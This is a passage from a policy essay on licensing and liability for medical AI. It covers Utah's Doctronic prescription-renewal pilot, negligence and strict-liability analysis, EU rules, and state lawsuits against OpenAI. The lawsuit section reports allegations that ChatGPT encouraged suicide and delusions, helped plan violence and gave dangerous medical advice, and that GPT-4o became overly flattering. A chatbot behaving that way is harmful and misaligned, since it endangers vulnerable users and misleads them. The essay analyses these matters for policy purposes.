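The proposals are much less exact about when a system should lose its licence. Penn LDI's outline lets a hospital deactivate a model that misses the hospital's own quality thresholds, and lets the licensing board act on complaints or poor results. It sets no harm rate or test score that would automatically lead to revocation. A developer would know what score its system needs to get a licence, but not what harm rate would make it lose one. The board could fix this by writing a maximum harm rate into each licence. If a system exceeded that rate, the board would first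 narrow the system's permitted uses, then revoke the licence if the rate did not fall.

### Whether a licence would work for software

A good exam score does not show that a system will help patients. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used any other source they liked. Participants left out details or did not take up the right suggestion, and a licensing exam does not test for either problem.

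Supporters can reply that this is what the residency is for. Bergman also wants every hospital to test a system on its own patients, and points to a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose vendor had reported good results. Researchers at the University of Michigan found in 2021 that the program missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital. The residency would quickly catch failures that common, but catching rare ones would take many thousands of supervised cases.

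Updates are harder to license because a developer may replace its model several times between annual tests. The licence should therefore name a version, and the board could borrow the FDA's change plans to allow routine updates. Licensing only the base model would not be enough, because deployers can fine-tune it. Bergman similarly criticised a White House plan to review powerful models before release, arguing that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Bressman's proposal partly addresses this by requiring each hospital to approve its own use of the system.

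Medical boards also seem a poor choice to police software. Few of their doctors, lawyers and investigators can examine a model, and their cases against doctors already take so long that a developer might replace a model before a case about it ended. The FDA has more technical knowledge, but Reuters reported that about 15 of some 40 AI scientists in one of its main research units had left after staff cuts in 2025. Developers' fees could pay for more specialists, and a board could suspend a model while it investigated. Software cases might also move faster than cases against doctors, because a developer can keep complete logs and rerun the disputed case, but a board would need the power to demand those logs within days.

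Free-market critics worry more about who could afford a licence. In *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Singer (2026) argued that central gatekeeping slows innovation, protects established companies and leaves it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Singer was answering surgeons who wanted to lead the governance of AI in operating theatres, but much of the argument applies to Bressman's proposal. Doctors have long used licensing rules to limit competition from nurse practitioners, often with little evidence that patients benefited. Singer would rely instead on liability for whoever controls a decision, open reporting of failures, voluntary certification by competing organisations, and patients' freedom to accept or refuse AI.

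Licensing does endanger competition, because a large developer can pay for thousands of supervised cases more easily than a small one and may help to write the exam. But Singer's alternative relies heavily on patients, who can neither sue over an error they never learn about nor choose a better program. Liability also applies only after somebody is hurt. A public fund for supervised trials, open to any developer, would address the competition problem better than giving up the trials. Low-risk tasks could also have a cheaper licence, since a system that reminds people to take their tablets does not need a surgeon's exams.

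A different proposal, made by the law professor Chinmayi Sharma in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. Sharma argued that unsafe AI often comes from engineers who do not know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Engineers would write technical standards for each field, and the profession would discipline its own members. An engineer who refused to release an unsafe diagnostic tool could then cite a professional duty that outranked the employer's deadline. The threat of losing the licence would also deter careless work.

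But hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and the executive who decides to release it may not be an engineer. Most American states do not require licences for engineers who work for manufacturers, so even aircraft designers generally work without one. Construction offers a more workable precedent, in which a licensed engineer must approve the plans for a bridge and is accountable for them. A regulator could require one named engineer to sign off each release of a medical AI system after seeing its test results and known faults. The system itself would still need regulation, because a conscientious engineer can approve one that turns out to be dangerous.

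### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah tried a bolder approach than either proposal. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI. The office agreed to let Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions, use the chatbot to renew prescriptions for Utah residents, and the service began in January 2026.

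A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks the prescription against a national record of dispensed drugs and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. It covers about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injections. Difficult cases go to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for one at any time.

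The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces doctors' review in three phases. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
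| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Harmless results in phase one are weak evidence that the AI is safe on its own, because a doctor can stop its mistakes. Phase two is the first real test of whether it is. If each of the 1,000 patients has one renewal and nobody is seriously harmed, the rule of three supports a claim that the rate of serious harm is below about 1 in 330. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month in phase three and two of them are dangerous, reviewers who sample 5% have about a 1 in 10 chance of seeing at least one. Sampling 10% raises that chance to about 1 in 5.

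Doctronic must measure how often doctors agree with the AI, how many requests the AI approves, and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. It must send Utah monthly reports and pass on any injuries it learns of. Either side can end the pilot at any time for any reason, and the agreement lapses if Doctronic breaks its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem. But the agreement does not set an error rate at which the pilot must stop, or specify how often doctors must agree with the AI before the system can enter the next phase.

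The state also agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals without a licence. It gave similar protection to any doctor who is named as the prescriber but has no contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue. However, once doctors are no longer directly involved, the licensing authorities may have nobody to discipline for a bad renewal, and their main sanction becomes ending or narrowing the pilot.

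### The medical board's call to suspend

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor must consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it now conflicts with something else. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

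The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested that the board had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

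The state had the better argument about the immediate danger, because suspension in phase one would have removed a service in which a doctor already approved each renewal. But the board was more convincing on procedure, since it should have seen the plan before patients did. The agreement also set no values for the benchmarks, which weakened the promise to cancel if they were missed.

The board's intervention still led the state to propose tighter rules on 6 May, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Doctronic would have to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the system would have to ask about bleeding, other drugs and planned operations, and pass any worrying answer to a doctor. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test.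 This seems inconsistent with officials' statement in the same memorandum that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state also wanted Doctronic to drop a term disclaiming liability for malpractice.

The hardest question was whether the AI should be allowed to renew a prescription without seeing the patient's full medical record. The office acknowledged that records matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot covers, but it decided to encourage access to them rather than require it. Its reasons were largely about the care patients would otherwise get. Pharmacists can already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and online doctors often renew drugs for patients they have never met. About 22% of Utah adults also have no primary care provider, so a strict rule would have excluded many of the people who most needed the service.

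The comparison is reasonable, but the office weakened it by citing an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines properly. Many of them had a valid prescription and stopped taking the drug for other reasons, so the figure does not show how many lives easier renewals would save.

### What the pilot has found

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

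When a doctor questioned a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it. At least one doctor was satisfied with 97% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second would also be dissatisfied with about 22 of those. If no doctor reviewed the renewals beforehand, all 65 would go straight to the pharmacy.

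The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and so could raise the score but not lower it. A fairer check would also have a second doctor review a random sample of the renewals the first had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The figure also measures agreement, not safety, just as the error rate in the Kenyan clinics was not a harm rate. Two doctors can agree on a renewal that later harms someone, and a doctor who asks for a blood test may find that the result is normal.

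There is less evidence on injuries. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

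Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one. To its credit, the state has been more cautious than the agreement required. But Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check a 10% sample of cases in phase two, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review all cases. If the state allowed that change, reviewers would check renewals for about 100 of the 1,000 patients in phase two, and the first real test of the AI alone would lose most of its value.

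The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, considers the system a medical device and told KUER that the usual federal and state checks were both missing (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). Utah can waive only its own rules, so the system would still need federal clearance if it is a device that requires it.

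Meanwhile, Utah has approved more ambitious systems. A second company, Legion Health, may renew some psychiatric drugs. In September 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Doctors approve prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they review prescriptions after the AI issues them, and later they check a weekly sample. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, had warned that approving one modest use could quickly lead to larger ones. Acne creams are fairly safe and Nolla's system can choose only from approved treatments, so a short period of advance approval is defensible here, but it would be a poor precedent for riskier drugs.

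Utah is also considering a licence like the one Bressman and colleagues proposed. The state's slides for its medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list "physician licensure" for AI as one long-term option, with an FDA assessment, a digital residency under state supervision and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Officials also asked the board to help judge about 40 new proposals. The board could start by asking each company to state, before its first patient, the error rate at which doctors would resume checking every prescription.

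## Who is liable when the error rate was known in advance

If Doctronic had told Utah before launch that its AI would wrongly renew 1 prescription in 50, a patient harmed by a wrong renewal could show a court that figure, but it would not win the case. Surgeons also know their death rates, and they seldom owe damages for deaths in line with those rates. A known rate matters more when a court asks whether the developer could have lowered it at little expense, or whether the developer warned the people at risk.

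### Negligence and the surgeon's expected deaths

A surgeon owes every patient a *duty of care* and commits a *breach* by falling below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. To win damages, the patient must also show that the breach caused the injury.

If a patient dies after a competent bypass operation, the family usually cannot prove a breach of duty, even though the surgeon knew the risk, because other competent surgeons lose patients too and the patient agreed to the risk.

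A surgeon can be liable for a known risk if he did not tell the patient about it. In the English case of Chester v Afshar (2004), a neurosurgeon did not warn a patient that her back operation carried a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. He operated competently, but she suffered that damage. She admitted that she might have had the operation later, at the same risk, but the House of Lords still held him liable by three votes to two. The majority thought the duty to warn would otherwise have little effect.

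A known rate also helps a court decide which precautions were reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand gave the usual formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

The scan reader causes 50 injuries in 100,000 cases a year, 10 of them from the fault with metal implants. Suppose 2,000 of the scans show implants, a radiologist's check costs £25 a scan, and each injury costs £100,000.

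| Precaution | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented | Loss prevented | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the 2,000 scans with implants | £50,000 | 8 | £800,000 | Yes |
| Check the other 98,000 as well | £2.45 million | 12 | £1.2 million | Probably not |

A developer that considered only whether to check every scan would compare £2.5 million with £2 million and wrongly conclude that no check was worthwhile. Once the developer arranges the implant check, 42 injuries a year remain. The developer knows they will happen, but on these figures it is no more negligent than the bypass surgeon.

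If the developer had measured the error rate, the patient can point to those figures instead of having to persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have found the implant fault. The developer's knowledge of the risk can also increase the damages. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation, because Ford had known from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous and had decided against cheap repairs.

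### Defective products and missing warnings

An injured person can also sue the manufacturer of a defective product. Under *strict liability*, the claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Every copy of a program is the same, so disputes about software usually concern its design or its warnings.

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. The second test is close to Hand's formula. Neither strictly depends on what the developer knew, though the developer's records may show that a safer design was available.

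A developer's advance knowledge matters most for its duty to warn. In most American states, a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about, so a developer that had measured the implant fault and told no hospital would have almost no defence. Disclosing only an overall error rate would not be much of a warning, because the hospital would know how many mistakes to expect but not that it should double-check patients with implants.

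With medical products, the manufacturer can often meet this duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient. In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, the law professor Frank Pasquale criticises broad versions of this rule because they let technology companies pass all responsibility to the doctor. A warning also doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the developer could easily have made safer, and it doesn't help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car.

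### Who pays when a doctor follows bad advice

Several parties may share liability for the same injury.

| Who may have to pay | Usual grounds | Effect of a known error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Followed advice that a competent colleague would have questioned | Small, unless somebody told the clinician |
| Hospital | An employee's negligence, or its own careless choice or monitoring of the system | Large if it ignored bad results |
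| Company that offers AI directly to the public | Negligence, and perhaps product liability | Large, because no clinician checks the output |
| Developer | Negligence, defective design or failure to warn | Large if it could have repaired the fault or warned of it |

*Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), by the doctors' defence organisation Medical Protection, warns that British doctors could become a "liability sink", held liable for developers' mistakes because the law gives patients no clear route to the developer. A doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting good AI advice or for following bad advice.

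The paper describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a general practitioner follows software that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds so badly that she needs surgery. In the other, software finds nothing wrong with a chest X-ray that shows signs of lung cancer. A radiologist, reassured, misses them too, and the patient dies. Medical Protection thinks the doctor and the developer should both be liable in each case.

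The cases also show why the doctor should bear some liability. The warfarin patient had recently suffered vomiting and diarrhoea, which can make the drug's effect harder to predict, and a careful doctor might have questioned a higher dose. The radiologist was there to give an independent opinion. Courts would judge both doctors by what a competent colleague would have done with the same software, so following a wrong recommendation is not automatically negligent. Their defence would be much stronger if the developer had known that its software often failed on such patients and had not told the doctors.

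Doctors may also be less exposed financially than the warning suggests. NHS hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence, and since 2019 a state scheme has covered most negligence claims against general practitioners in England. Medical Protection accepts that taxpayers ultimately pay for NHS claims, but doctors in private practice need their own cover. Medical Protection also has an interest in the outcome because it helps to pay claims against its members. But other medical bodies share the concern. In *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* (2026), the Royal Australasian College of Physicians (RACP) warned that its members risked sole liability.

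British law leaves a gap because the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products, was written for physical goods. According to Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*, an expert group called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought the Act would apply to AI inside a product such as a smart fridge but not to standalone AI. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act.

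The gap matters because it affects how defendants divide the damages. Suppose a doctor is 30% responsible for a £100,000 injury and the developer 70%. If both are legally liable, the patient can generally claim the full £100,000 from either, and if the doctor's insurer pays, it can recover £70,000 from the developer. If the software is not a product and nobody can prove that the developer was careless, the insurer recovers nothing. A contract between a hospital and a developer can also prevent the hospital from recovering the developer's share. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026) reports Medical Protection's complaint that AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform.

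### Whether strict liability would deter useful systems

Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability. Pasquale would limit strict liability to AI that replaces a doctor and apply negligence to AI that assists one. Under Pasquale's rule, Doctronic would face negligence claims while doctors approved every prescription renewal in advance, and strict liability once renewals went straight to the pharmacy.

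Pasquale's distinction makes sense because a patient can hardly prove that software fell below the standard of a reasonable professional when no professional was involved. But it could encourage companies to employ a doctor who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour, just to qualify for the more lenient rule. A court would have to decide whether the doctor had enough time and information to disagree.

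The usual objection to strict liability is that it deters useful systems. Paying for all 42 remaining injuries would cost the scan reader's developer £4.2 million a year, or £42 a scan. The developer still would not check the other 98,000 scans, because checking them would cost £2.45 million and save only £1.2 million. Strict liability would therefore compensate more patients but would not necessarily make the developer take more precautions, although it would give the developer a reason to look for cheaper ones.

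The developer might also leave the market. If hospitals would pay only £30 a scan towards its liability costs, it would lose £12 on each scan. Patients would then get the fallback, which injures 120 people per 100,000, compared with 42 for the AI. The hospital doesn't have to pay for the fallback's injuries unless somebody was negligent, so strict liability for AI alone can make the safer service look more expensive.

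This objection is strong, but £42 is an upper limit, because strict liability covers only injuries from defects and some misread scans may be unavoidable. Pasquale would also let legislators cap damages. A cap of £50,000 would halve the cost to £21 a scan but leave half of patients' losses uncompensated. A fairer solution would be a fund that compensates patients for both AI and human errors without proof of fault, as New Zealand's does for injuries from medical treatment. Medical Protection predicts that strict liability would speed up the adoption of AI by making doctors trust it more, but offers no evidence.

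### European duties to act on known harm

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to act on known dangers whether or not anyone sues. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI for emergency triage and many medical devices.

- Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. If it learns that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate and tell the authorities.
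- Article 73 requires the developer to report a serious incident once it finds a likely link to its system, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread incident or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Medical devices mostly follow the reporting rules in device law instead.
- Under Article 79, national authorities must evaluate a system that they have reason to think is dangerous. If it breaks the rules, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and can restrict or ban it if the company does not comply.

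The Act sets no numerical limit, as Levy and Perl complained, and deVadoss adds that it does not say how confident anyone must be that a system complies or how long that finding remains valid. Expecting injuries does not exempt a developer from reporting them. If all 50 of the scan reader's injuries were serious and fell under Article 73, the developer would send about one report a week.

Amendments in 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Authorities can probably use Article 79 already, because it is not limited to high-risk systems, but they have fewer rules to enforce with it until those dates.

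A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk merely because people ask it about their health. But since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to require them to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine those that refuse.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Medical Protection explains that developers can be liable for unsafe updates and cannot exclude this liability by contract. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect too difficult to prove, a court can presume either one when it is probable. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply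 in Northern Ireland too, but not in the rest of the UK.

The directive gives developers little reason to stay ignorant of a fault. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. A company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a developer cannot use this defence merely because it never looked for the defect.

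### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In the United States, nine states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive business practices. It argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that OpenAI could have used a safer design. It also alleges OpenAI ignored warnings from its own scientists and rushed the safety review of GPT-4o. It names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

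Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, helping people plan violence and giving dangerous medical advice. A claim about misleading statements is easier to prove in one respect, because the state does not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. A violation counts as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

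Injured users and bereaved families have also sued. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve such cases together, according to The National Law Review. A campaign group and its partners filed four more in October.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In court, OpenAI has mainly disputed causation and duty. It said that ChatGPT had told Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according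 to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Not knowing which user will be violent is a reasonable defence to the claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody about the gunman. It is a weaker defence of ChatGPT's design, because a developer can make a chatbot refuse to help plan attacks without knowing who will ask.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 150,000 and 70,000 people. These are not harm rates, because most of these people may have been ill before they opened ChatGPT, and the figures do not show how many it helped or harmed.

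In the same report, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% in real conversations on these subjects. On a deliberately hard test about suicide and self-harm, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

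These figures would help a claimant show that OpenAI could foresee that suicidal people would use ChatGPT, but they would not prove that ChatGPT caused a death. Even a true harm rate might not prove causation in an individual case. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 users had a psychotic episode in a year, compared with 2 in 10,000 similar people who did not use the chatbot. If the difference was due to the chatbot, it would account for a third of the episodes among users. That would be a serious public harm, but no user could show from the rate alone that the chatbot had probably caused their episode. The rate among users would have to be more than double the rate among similar non-users to show that. In practice, claimants rely heavily on what the chatbot wrote to the user.

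The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product concerns Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and the company argued that software could not be a product. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the design claim, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

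A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its expression, because the design determines what it writes. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a sentence that encourages a delusion could be both a design fault and expression. The ruling also decided only that the claim could go ahead, and Character.AI later settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026). In April 2026 another federal judge let a wrongful death suit against OpenAI proceed, but the dispute was about whether to wait for related state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A bill in New Jersey would settle the question there by making chatbots products subject to strict liability.

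### Running a system past its alarm or expiry date

A claimant could avoid much of the argument about reasonable care if the developer or deployer had broken a clear safety rule. Under the American doctrine of *negligence per se*, breaking a law designed to prevent a particular kind of accident counts as a breach of duty. deVadoss proposes applying this to AI through a regulation that would require the deployer to file a record of the system's maximum failure rate, how the deployer will monitor it, the fallback and the record's expiry date. Running the system after an alarm, or after the expiry date without a new audit, would be a breach in itself.

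deVadoss compares the record to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly. The proposal would greatly help patients, who could prove a breach from the date of the alarm and the system's logs. It would also give deployers a strong reason to respond. They would still have a defence if the breach made no difference, since a patient whom the system injured the day after its record expired would have to show that a timely audit would have prevented the injury.

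The rule could cause harm if it always required withdrawal, because some alarms are false and switching to the fallback can do more harm than it prevents. American negligence law partly addresses this by generally excusing people who break a safety rule when obeying it would be more dangerous. A hospital could therefore keep the scan reader running after an alarm if the only alternative was the fallback with 120 injuries. But it would risk a lawsuit in which its defense depended on its estimate of the fallback's harm rate, and many hospitals would withdraw the system to avoid that risk.

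The rule that would have suited the 737 MAX would also work better here. A deployer would be in breach unless, within a few days of an alarm, it withdrew the system, restricted it, or filed its reasons for continuing to use it. A court could still find those reasons unreasonable.

The regulator should also set the alarm's sensitivity, because a deployer could set it too low. The absence of an alarm should not count as proof that the deployer took care, because the monitor in deVadoss's simulation raised an alarm in only 45% of runs when the failure rate rose from 2% to 8%.

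### Whether liability discourages measurement

Developers may measure less if the results end up in court. Suppose 5 of the 42 remaining patients injured by the scan reader discover the error for themselves. If the developer phones every patient to measure the scan reader's harm rate, all 42 may find out, and under strict liability the developer's bill could rise from £500,000 to £4.2 million.

The lawsuits against OpenAI show that this worry is realistic. In April 2025 the company explained publicly why GPT-4o had become too flattering, and Florida quotes that explanation in its complaint against the company. The plaintiffs in the eight later suits cite OpenAI's admissions about a security incident. Jurors may also punish companies for calculating risks. In experiments published by the economist Kip Viscusi in 2000, mock jurors did not reward companies for carefully weighing the cost of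 safety against lives, and tended to impose higher punitive damages on companies that had put a higher value on a life.

Ignorance is only a partial defence, because negligence law also covers dangers that a company should have discovered. But the claimant has to prove what the company would have found if it had looked, which is expensive without the company's data.

American hospitals faced the same problem with peer review. Most states prevent patients who sue from obtaining the review committee's records, and a 2005 federal law gives similar protection to safety information that hospitals send to approved organisations. These rules let doctors criticise a colleague's work without creating evidence for the patient's lawsuit. The rules do not cover the patient's medical notes, so the patient can still ask another expert to judge the same treatment. Even with these protections, the inspector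 general found that hospitals had failed to record about half of the harm events.

The law should not protect all of AI developers' safety data from disclosure. A surgical patient has medical notes and knows who operated, but someone harmed by software may have only the developer's records as evidence. The law could protect engineers' frank discussion of why a fault occurred but require the developer to disclose the logs, the number of injuries and the number of uses. Developers would then get less protection than pilots get for their reports to NASA.

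Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already gives repairs similar protection in American courts. It bars claimants from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, though they can use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies this. Without such a rule, OpenAI's rise from 77% to 91% could count as an admission that the earlier version was defective, and a company would have a reason to delay its next repair.

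Legislators could also penalize developers that don't measure harm. British auditors treat a hospital that sends no data as if it had reached alarm level. A court could similarly presume that a widely used AI system had caused the kind of injury it was prone to cause, unless the developer produced a properly measured harm rate. This would give the developer in the example a reason to phone its patients.
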